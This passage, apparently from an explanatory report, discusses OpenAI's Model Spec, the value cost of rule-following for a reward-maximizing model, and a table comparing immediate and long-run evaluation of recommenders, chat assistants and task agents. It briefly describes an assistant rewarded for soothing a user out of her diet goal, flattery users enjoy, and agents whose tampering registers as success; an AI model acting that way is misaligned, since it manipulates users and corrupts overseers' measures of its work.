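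Mowshowitz regrets one change, which lets users override the rule that the model should control and communicate its side effects. OpenAI did not change its strictest principles, which in its *Model Spec* (2025) already included human control over how AI is used and a ban on using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

A model that follows these rules incurs a rational value loss whenever the action with the highest Q* would break one of them. The rules limit what the model may do for a distant reward, but they don't shorten its horizon.

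The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but training may not achieve this. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that, according to OpenAI, the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

A rule and a reward can also conflict. Training on long-term satisfaction could reward an assistant for soothing Alice until she stops caring about her diet. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should remind her of her original request and let her decide.

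### Comparing the two verdicts

In the table, an immediate verdict covers one recommendation, reply or action when it is made, and a long-run verdict covers the results over the whole period measured. Task agents are the tool-using systems from earlier sections, which can forget a constraint the user stated many turns ago.

| Product | An immediate verdict catches | An immediate verdict misses | A long-run verdict catches | A long-run verdict misses |
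|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Videos that viewers ignore or close at once | Lost trust after clickbait; too many similar videos | Viewers who leave early or come back less often | Whether people watch more because the videos suit them or because their tastes have changed |
| Chat assistant | Rude, useless or obviously wrong replies | Flattery that the user enjoys | Advice that the user comes to regret | Changes in what satisfies the user; serious harm to a few people, hidden in an average |
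| Task agent | Impossible or plainly forbidden actions | Forgotten constraints; small risks that add up; the value of preparation | Failed tasks; violations over a whole run | Tampering that registers as success; which action caused a failure |
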